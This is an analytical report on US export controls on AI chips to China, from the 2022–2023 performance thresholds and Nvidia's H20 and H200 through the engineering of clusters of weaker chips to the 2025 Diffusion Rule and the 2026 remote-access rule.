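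The table applies both rules to Nvidia's data-centre chips. The TPP and density figures come from Rhodium Group, except those for the H20, which did not yet exist in 2022.

| Chip | TPP | Density | October 2022 rule, for China | October 2023 rule, for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | Licence | Licence |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | No licence | Licence |
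| L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | No licence | Advance notice |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | Not yet made | No licence |
| V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | No licence | No licence |

### The H20

Rhodium Group read the 2023 rule as a message to chip designers not to "even bother" developing powerful chips for China, because the rules would catch up with them. Nvidia had new designs within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* named the H20, L20 and L2. The most powerful was the H20, which used the same silicon as the H100 but with much of the processing capacity removed.

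Tom's Hardware lists the H20's speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Dividing that by the 814 square millimetres of the H100's silicon gives a density of 2.91, which matches the rounded 2.9 in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). The rule counts the whole area, including circuits that Nvidia switched off.

The H20 avoids the licence requirement because its TPP is below 4,800 and its density below 5.92. It avoids the notice requirement by much less, with a TPP 32 points (1.3%) under 2,400 and a density 9% under 3.2. The TPP limit was the tighter constraint, because on silicon of that size Nvidia could have raised TPP to about 2,600 before reaching a density of 3.2.

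A buyer would need about 6.7 H20s to match the peak performance of one H100, and would be paying for 6.7 times as much silicon. The density test therefore made the legal substitute wasteful to manufacture. But link speed was no longer part of the test, so Nvidia had no regulatory reason to limit it. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* reported links of 900 GB/s for the H20, compared with 400 GB/s for the A800. The H20 also had better memory than the H100, with 96 GB against 80 GB and a bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s against 3.35 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware.

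### What the formula leaves out

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory, and neither TPP nor density measures it. SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 was more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, despite having 15% of the H100's TPP.

A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose a language model consists of 70 billion 8-bit numbers, or 70 gigabytes. To produce each piece of text, about one word, the chip has to read all the numbers from memory and perform roughly 140 billion operations. Reading takes 21 milliseconds on the H100 and 17.5 on the H20, while the arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either chip. The H20 therefore produces about 57 words a second for one user, and the H100 about 48.

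The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many people at once, because the chip can read the model once for all of them but has to do the arithmetic separately for each. With 100 users in this example, the arithmetic takes the H20 47 milliseconds, while the H100 is still limited by its memory speed and takes 21. The two chips are about equal at 44 users. Real systems also have to store and read each user's conversation, which makes memory more important than this example suggests. Training usually involves large batches of data, so processing speed matters more and the H100 has a much bigger lead.

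In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind used beside AI chips (BIS, 2024). The controls cover memory sold as a component, so they did not stop sales of the H20, which came with its memory already attached.

The density test also exempts any chip with a TPP below 1,600, however dense it is. A chip just below that limit, made with the H100's technology, would occupy about 82 square millimetres, and ten of them would match the peak performance of one H100 with no extra silicon. The rule adds together the TPP of chips on one circuit board, so the buyer would have to put them on separate boards connected by slower links. The system's usefulness for training would depend on those links.

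### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China and other countries under an American arms embargo, according to the company's securities filing (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The new restrictions also applied to the MI308, which AMD had designed for the same market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025).

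The government had restricted a chip for features that the 2023 formula ignored. It based the new threshold on one company's product and told that company directly, rather than publishing a general rule with numerical limits.

The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Tom's Hardware calculated that the H20 was 34 to 67 times slower than the H100 at high-precision arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, so it would be a poor choice for much traditional supercomputing. Its memory and links make its use for AI a more plausible concern.

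Rhodium Group warned in 2023 that companies designing chips close to the threshold would have to allow for the risk of another rule change. The warning proved accurate when Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. But Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips in the same quarter, which shows why a company might accept that risk.

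According to Fortune (2025), the Trump administration signalled in late July that it might allow H20 sales as part of its trade truce with China. The ban was then three and a half months old, and the chip had not changed since it was imposed.

### January 2026: licences for the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 6.7 times that of the H20. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that officials hoped to slow China's development of its own chips while keeping Nvidia's newest products out of reach. Each H200 would have to pass through the United States for inspection, and the government would collect a 25% duty there.

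Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider licences for China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. This was the first time a published threshold included memory bandwidth. Chips above the 2023 thresholds still need a licence, and the 2026 thresholds determine which of them have a realistic chance of getting one.

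The rule also limits volume. For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total TPP the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to such customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. A chip made only for China, like the A800 or H20, would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero.

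BIS now requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment of these exports and confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed, rather than relying on the manufacturer's stated specifications. The exporter must also explain any change to the product's specifications since its launch.

American approval did not lead to many deliveries. RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reported in March that Nvidia was restarting production but had earned nothing yet from the small number of chips officials had approved. By May, ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*, they held off buying after guidance from the Chinese government, which worried about hidden vulnerabilities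 in chips that had passed through the United States. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

In the quarter to 25 October 2026 Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, and several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

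The $2.4 billion can't have paid for all 600,000 chips, because each would then have cost $4,000, far less than chips of this kind normally sell for. Either most of the waiting chips were missing from that quarter's sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high. In both cases, far fewer chips had reached Chinese data centres than the American licences allowed. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped.

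The November 2026 rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies applies to the categories of chip defined in 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### Compliance or a misplaced line

Nvidia legally developed the chips it designed beneath the 2022 thresholds, according to CSET. In 2023, responding to a comment about companies' internal checks, BIS wrote that "compliance programs are designed to follow the rules as they are written". If the government wanted Chinese buyers to have weaker chips, a company that makes such chips for them is doing what the threshold encourages.

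The opposing view is that a threshold is in the wrong place if a chip just beneath it does the restricted work almost as well. The A800 is good evidence for this view, because BIS decided that chips outside the 2022 rule were nearly as useful for training as the restricted ones and changed the rule within a year.

The H20 is a harder case because whether the threshold was well placed depends on which work the government wanted to restrict. The 2023 rule justified its new measures mainly by the need to control chips for training AI, and the H20 was much weaker than the H100 at that. The threshold was reasonably well placed for this aim, but badly placed if the government also wanted to limit how many people or military systems a Chinese company could serve with a finished model. The critics are therefore objecting to the aim, and a more accurate measure of training performance would not have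 satisfied them.

Later changes to the threshold don't settle the argument. A government may redraw a threshold because it was technically wrong or because the government now wants something else, and the new numbers alone aren't enough to tell which. In April 2025 the US government treated the H20 as too powerful to sell freely, and eight months later Trump offered China a chip with 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The technical facts had hardly changed, but officials now saw licensed sales as a way to slow Chinese competitors and bring in revenue.

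Specifications also don't show what buyers did with the chips. The H20's data sheet is consistent with using the chip to run a chatbot, train a small model, recommend videos or analyse military images. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 might be used in supercomputers, which its specifications could neither confirm nor rule out. Since January 2026 exporters have had to certify that licensed chips are not for military use and list the Chinese companies that will use them remotely, but laboratory tests of the chips cannot verify either statement.

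## Engineering evidence on combining many weaker chips

The combined peak performance of a group of chips is how much work they could do if none of them ever waited. Chips wait for their own memory, for data from other chips and for repairs, and they usually wait more as the group grows. Whether several weaker chips can replace one restricted chip depends on how much time they lose this way. Engineers have published many measurements since 2024, though most of these engineers work for the companies that built the systems.

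### Why training needs many chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2.8 million hours of chip time to train DeepSeek-V3, a language model it released in December 2024, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A single chip would have needed about 320 years and could not have held the model in its memory.

Engineers divide a training run among many chips in several ways. Under data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different text, and the groups combine their results after every step. Under pipeline parallelism, each chip handles a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next chip. Tensor parallelism splits individual calculations among chips and needs the fastest links, so engineers usually keep it inside one server.

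Many recent models are also mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token (a piece of text about as long as a short word). Under expert parallelism, different chips hold different experts, so the chips have to send tokens to one another in every layer.

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak performance that goes into the model's arithmetic, is low even on the best hardware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a run on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% after counting the slow periods that followed restarts. Three chips, each with a third of a strong chip's peak performance, can therefore replace it if they match its low utilisation.

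Larger groups of chips tend to waste more of their computing time. In an ordinary training run, every chip has to finish a step before any chip can start the next, so the slowest one sets the pace. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that China Telecom's engineers stopped background programs from interrupting the ordinary processors that feed work to the AI chips. Removing these delays sped up training by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192.

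Failures also become more frequent as clusters grow. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026) simulates clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. A cluster of 150,000 such chips has a failure every three and a half minutes. Even if the remaining chips can keep working, that cluster spends only 88% of its capacity on useful work, and a cluster of 2.4 million chips spends 40%. At 10,000 chips the loss would be around 1%, so failures are a small part of the disadvantage of using weaker chips until clusters become very large.

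Data movement may also limit the size of a single training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, companies cannot efficiently train a model with more than about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in three months, because moving data would take longer than the arithmetic. That is about 5,000 times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's training used. Weaker chips should reach such a limit with smaller runs, because more of them must exchange data to do the same work.

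### DeepSeek's H800s

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. The links between the eight chips in a server run at 400 GB/s instead of the H100's 900. Data travelled between servers over a standard network at 50 GB/s per chip.

The engineers arranged the work so that the chips rarely had to wait for the links. They saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, which depends most on fast links inside the server. They also designed a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets a chip calculate on one batch of data while it exchanges the results of another. According to the technical report, the main communication can overlap completely with the calculations.

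Published figures give a rough estimate of how fully DeepSeek used its H800 chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports about 250 billion operations per token, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The main training run therefore took 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations over about 2.7 million chip-hours, or 380 trillion operations per second on each chip. The H800's peak for 16-bit numbers is about 990 trillion, so utilisation was about 39%. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and utilisation measured against that peak was nearer 20%. Both figures are normal for Nvidia chips with full-speed links.

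The slower links on the H800 added little to DeepSeek's computing time, though its engineers had to do a lot of work to compensate. This supports BIS's 2023 conclusion that limiting link speed had done little to hold back training. But the H800 has the same processing speed as the H100, so the case doesn't show whether chips with slower processors can replace faster ones.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix

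Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a better test of that, because it combines 384 Ascend 910C chips, each about a third as fast as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Blackwells. The table shows the article's estimates, except Nvidia's performance figure, which comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

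| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 180 quadrillion | 300 quadrillion |
| Peak per chip | 2,500 trillion | 780 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 1 | 2.1 times as much |
| Electrical power | 1 | 4.1 times as much |
| Power per operation | 1 | 2.5 times as much |

Huawei thus gets 1.7 times the peak performance from 5.3 times as many chips. The system fills 16 racks and uses 6,912 optical transceivers (devices that turn electrical signals into light), or 18 per chip. Nvidia announced a similar optical system in 2022 but never put it into production, because it was too expensive, unreliable and power-hungry. Patel and colleagues think the extra power consumption matters little in China, which has plenty of electricity and is short of chips.

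*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei's expensive links move data between servers less than 3% slower than it moves inside one server. Most of the paper's authors work at Huawei.

A system's peak performance doesn't show how much training it gets done. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a model with 718 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Utilisation reached 30.0%, compared with 18.9% in an earlier setup on about 4,000 chips. Throughput rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens a second, so each chip did about 60% more work, mainly because of better software. A company that cannot tune its software this well would need about 60% more chips for the same result.

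Utilisation figures from different companies aren't strictly comparable, because engineers differ in how they count both the arithmetic done and the chip's peak speed. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) measures Huawei's newer machines against a peak of about 353 trillion operations per second, apparently for one half of the two-part 910C. The CloudMatrix figures imply about 390 trillion. A run at 39% of the lower peak would be at 35% of the higher one. Even so, a result of 30% is good evidence that weaker chips can work about as efficiently as strong ones in clusters of several thousand.

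CloudMatrix is also partly a product of leakage. Patel and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the processors in most Ascend 910B and 910C chips, that Huawei obtained these processors through another company, and that the chips' memory came from Samsung.

### Models trained on Chinese chips in 2026

In 2026 Chinese companies announced several models trained wholly on domestic chips. China Telecom trained TeleChat3, whose largest version has 105 billion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend 910B and released it in January. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026) noted that the company had not published its training efficiency or failure rates. In June the delivery company Meituan finished training LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, according to *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures* in Global Times, a Chinese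 state newspaper with an interest in good news about domestic chips.

China Telecom gave much more detail about its next model, Xing4.1, which has 285 billion parameters and which it trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The 910C is strong at multiplying large matrices but has less capacity for other arithmetic and less memory bandwidth. The engineers therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which gives the chip more of the work it does well. This raised training speed by about 10%, and removing pipeline parallelism raised it by 16%. These gains are relative to China Telecom's own alternatives, so they don't show how many Nvidia chips would have done the same work.

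DeepSeek moved more slowly. In April 2026 it announced a model that could run on Huawei chips, but two people in the semiconductor industry told The Business Times (*Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*) that DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips. By July, according to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), engineers had used a Huawei system for post-training (refinement after the main training) of the same family of models. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek will train its next major model on Huawei chips.

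These cases show that companies can train large models on Chinese chips, but not whether they can do so at the size of the largest American runs or how many extra chips they need.

### Running a trained model

Memory bandwidth often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does, as the H20 showed. Inference is also easier to divide among chips than training. A company can serve twice as many users by adding a second group of chips with no link to the first. But this doesn't make any single answer faster, because its speed depends on the memory and links within one group.

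Zhao and colleagues calculated how much slow links between chips limit the speed of an answer. They assumed that each chip holds one expert of DeepSeek-V3 and handles 32 tokens at a time. In each layer, every token travels to nine experts and back as about 7,000 numbers, at one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. This traffic comes to about 6 megabytes and takes 121 microseconds at 50 GB/s. The schedule that keeps the chips busy doubles the time to 242 microseconds per layer, or 14.8 milliseconds per token over 61 layers. A user can therefore get at most 67 tokens a second, however many groups of chips the company adds. At the 900 GB/s of Nvidia's 72-chip rack, the limit is about 1,200. Both figures assume ideal conditions and leave out software that guesses several tokens ahead, which can raise the speed.

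Measurements on CloudMatrix show the same trade-off between speed and volume. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, at about 20 tokens a second per user. Each Ascend chip produced 1,943 tokens a second in total, compared with published figures of 2,325 for an H800 and 2,172 for an H100. When they raised the speed to 67 tokens a second per user, output per chip fell to 538. A company serving users at the higher speed would need 3.6 times as many Ascend chips to produce the same amount of text.

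By December 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax had reported that its M4 model produced 1,589 tokens a second on each Ascend 950DT, a newer chip, at 100 tokens a second per user. According to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*, this matched smaller models on Nvidia's GB300, although the Ascend chip has half the memory bandwidth and 13% of the peak 4-bit performance. By peak performance alone, a buyer would need almost eight Ascend chips to replace one GB300. MiniMax compared different models and had designed its own for chips like the Ascend, so the result partly reflects good model design. Still, peak performance is a poor guide to how many weaker chips a company needs for inference.

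### Training across distant sites

Companies could also combine chips in separate buildings, cities or countries. Ordinary training is impractical over the internet because the sites have to exchange data after every step. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way, over a home connection of 60 megabits a second, would take about 5,000 years.

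In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method for training a model across several sites with much less traffic between them. Each site trains its own copy for many steps, then sends the others only the total change. Exchanging data every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic to a hundredth. Later versions compress the changes, send them while training continues, and let some sites fall behind or drop out.

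The first large test was INTELLECT-1, which the American company Prime Intellect trained in 2024. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a larger model, with 72 billion parameters. The groups of chips compute for 20 minutes, then spend 70 seconds exchanging data compressed more than 146-fold. The table also includes the newest Google experiments.

| Run | Largest model | Groups of chips | Connection | Reported result |
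|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion parameters | Up to 14, each with 8 H100s | Internet | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20, each with at least 8 B200s | Internet, 500 megabits a second down and 110 up | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | 8, with Google's own chips | About a hundredth of the usual traffic | Test scores equal to ordinary training |

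The percentages count only the time chips spend waiting for data, not any extra training needed because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that splitting a run among eight sites is equivalent to cutting its computing power by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a centralised one. This may be too pessimistic, because Douillard and colleagues found no clear loss with eight groups, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that these methods work better as models grow.

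Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size, which had trained on almost twice as much text. It scored lower on some other tests, including HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these results show that training over the internet works at this size but not that it can produce a leading model. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing power than those for the largest models of the time.

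A company with several data centres is much better placed to combine chips than volunteers on the internet. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) simulates training a model with 70 billion parameters and finds that chips spend more than 80% of their time computing once the links reach 10 to 20 gigabits a second. Google's researchers combined two types of chip whose speeds differed by 18% or more without making the faster ones wait, and the resulting model was as good as when they waited. That experiment used a model of only 2 billion parameters, but it suggests that a company could combine stockpiled, rented and domestic chips in one training run.

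Reinforcement learning, a part of modern training, suits scattered chips even better. The model produces many attempts at a problem, which is inference, and learns from the best ones. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run, had more than 800 contributing machines and used four times as much computing power to produce the attempts as to update the model.

### The cost of matching 1,000 strong chips

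A company replacing 1,000 strong chips with chips that have a third of the performance would need 3,000 of them if both clusters had the same utilisation. If the weaker cluster reached only 90% of the stronger one's utilisation, the company would need 3,000 ÷ 0.9 = 3,333 chips, and at 60% it would need 5,000. The 60% figure is realistic for a company with untuned software, because Huawei's earlier setup reached 63% of the utilisation of its improved one.

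Assume that a strong chip costs $40,000 and a weak one $15,000, including each chip's share of the servers and links. Assume also that a strong chip draws 2 kilowatts and a weak one 1.5, about the ratio in the CloudMatrix comparison, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | 1,000 strong chips | Weak chips at 90% | Weak chips at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 3,333 | 5,000 |
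| Power | 2 megawatts | 5 megawatts | 7.5 megawatts |
| Purchase | $40 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Electricity over four years | $5.6 million | $14 million | $21 million |
| Total | $45.6 million | $64 million | $96 million |

The weak cluster costs 1.4 times as much as the strong cluster at 90% efficiency and 2.1 times as much at 60%. Halving the price of electricity lowers these ratios only to 1.3 and 2.0, so cheap power helps less than a subsidy on the chips. To match the strong cluster's total cost, the weak chips would have to cost about $9,500 each at 90% efficiency and $4,900 at 60%.

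The example also shows how much a company would pay for smuggled chips. The strong chips are cheaper until the smugglers' premium reaches 46% at 90% efficiency, or 126% at 60% efficiency. Better software for domestic chips therefore reduces what smugglers can charge.

The calculation assumes that the company can buy as many weak chips as it wants. If factories cannot make 5,000 of them, the company does less work, whatever it is willing to pay. The calculation also doesn't apply to tasks where extra chips cannot help, such as producing very fast answers for a single user, or to runs so large that moving data takes most of the time.

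### Failed runs and undisclosed hardware

Companies mostly publish the training runs that worked. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and test runs. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. The company did not publish an account of that attempt. If other companies also leave such failures unpublished, the average efficiency of weaker chips is lower than in the published results.

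Companies also have reasons to hide which chips they used. A Chinese company that trained a model on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips may prefer to describe only the domestic chips that run the finished model. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the news agency AFP, in a report The Straits Times carried in December 2026, that Chinese companies were still training their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. Some apparent successes of weaker chips may therefore depend partly on restricted ones.

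Some published figures come from simulations. China Telecom reports that a new method for handling long texts processes user input 4.68 times as fast, but its engineers estimated this with Huawei's simulator and warn that real systems may perform less well. Huawei's simulation of its Pangu training run was about 10% too optimistic.

The most useful experiment would be to train the same model to the same quality on both kinds of chip and report the chip-hours and electricity for each, including restarts. None of these companies has published such a comparison.

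## Limits on total computing power and the renting of chips abroad

A threshold for a single chip doesn't limit how many chips a buyer can combine, and engineers have shown that many weaker or scattered chips can do much of the work of a few strong ones. A government can instead limit total computing power, but it must then specify whose chips count towards the total. If every company may import 1,000 chips, one person who owns twenty companies may import 20,000. A limit on the whole country prevents this, but honest importers must then compete for the same allowance. Neither limit affects a foreign customer who rents chips instead of importing them.

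In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published caps on the chips that countries and buyers could import, but never enforced them. Since 19 November 2026 it has limited the computing power that data centres abroad may provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a guide by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, describes three groups of countries. The United States and its close allies had almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab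 Emirates, each had a total cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

The guide compares this system to the Allies' rationing of neutral countries' imports in the First World War. But the Allies could base their rations on pre-war trade, whereas demand for AI chips was growing too fast for any past year's imports to show how many Poland would need in 2027.

A company in a capped country could apply to BIS for certification as a "validated end user". According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed, a certified company could import more than six times the TPP allowed for the rest of its country, but it had to review its compliance programme and its business with embargoed countries. The other importers competed for what was left of the cap.

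Small buyers could each import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). These purchases did not count towards the country's cap. The allowance equals 1,699 H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each, which matches the White House's description of "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs".

This made shell companies a concern. Ten of them in one country could together have imported 17,000 H100s a year, equal to a third of the country's three-year cap, without any of the chips counting toward it. To prevent this, officials would have needed to know who owned each buyer. They would also have needed reports from every seller, because no seller can see what a customer buys elsewhere.

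Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS dropped it that month, so nobody knows how well the caps would have worked or how many shell companies would have appeared.

### Why renting was lawful

In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

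The October 2023 rule on sales to Chinese companies abroad covered advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review, the rule did not expressly include computing power delivered as a service. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia could therefore apparently rent them from a Malaysian company.

BIS discouraged some of these rentals without banning them. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS declared in May 2025 that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" that the exporter must look into. The stated concern was that the models could help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

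In the May 2026 guidance that confirmed the 2023 licence requirement, BIS (2026) told "bona fide operators of data centers" that they did not have to stop using the chips they had. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS did not define a bona fide operator.

### Chinese customers in data centres abroad

Malaysia is the best-known location. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that the country had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the beginning of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies, and thought some of what Microsoft and Oracle had built there was probably for ByteDance too. His estimates are of electrical capacity and don't measure how many restricted chips the buildings held.

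The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia, where their employer was renting about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. If each server held eight chips, there were about 2,400 chips. In November 2025 the newspaper reported on a deal in Indonesia, where the telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 Nvidia racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips. The customer for their computing power was INF Tech, a company in Shanghai.

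National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of America's most advanced AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. It concludes that demand moved there from China as data centres opened to serve Chinese customers. Import totals are weaker evidence than a named customer, because they don't show who rented the chips or whether the chips stayed in the country.

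### The remote access rule

BIS's current rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. Officials review applications case by case.

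The requirement also applies after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement still applies when the chips are built into a foreign-made server, whereas other American export rules can exempt foreign-made products with little American content.

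"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter who wants to show that it did not know must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. According to National Law Review, BIS added the ownership check to keep companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

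Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A&O Shearman notes that the rule does not define the term and thinks it may be reasonable to assume it includes anything above 12 million TPP.

BIS did not write the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's advisory body on security. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes the credit line as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

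### How many chips make 12 million TPP

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can rent up to 757 of them to a Chinese company without passing the threshold of 12 million. National Law Review published the same calculation for newer hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
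| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The 32 racks in Indonesia that served INF Tech come to about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold.

The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not for how long. DeepSeek's V3 run took about two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A company renting 757 H100s could do the same computing in about five months, assuming equal efficiency. The threshold therefore slows a training run of that size without preventing it. By late 2026, that run was small by the standards of the leading companies. A run ten times larger would take more than four years on 757 H100s.

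The total includes only chips that the per-chip thresholds already restrict, so a data centre filled with chips just below those thresholds would have a total of zero under this rule.

It is also unclear whether BIS adds together the computing power of different Chinese customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building. Each uses 6.3 million TPP, and together they use 12.7 million. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in some places to computing power for "an entity" and in others for "companies". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to keep a total for each customer group, which suggests that each group has its own limit. An operator who wanted to be safe would add up the computing power of all its Chinese customers.

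### Linked sites and ultimate customers

A customer could easily avoid a limit on each data centre by dividing its chips among several buildings. BIS therefore also adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Legal 500 describes as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The links can be digital as well as physical.

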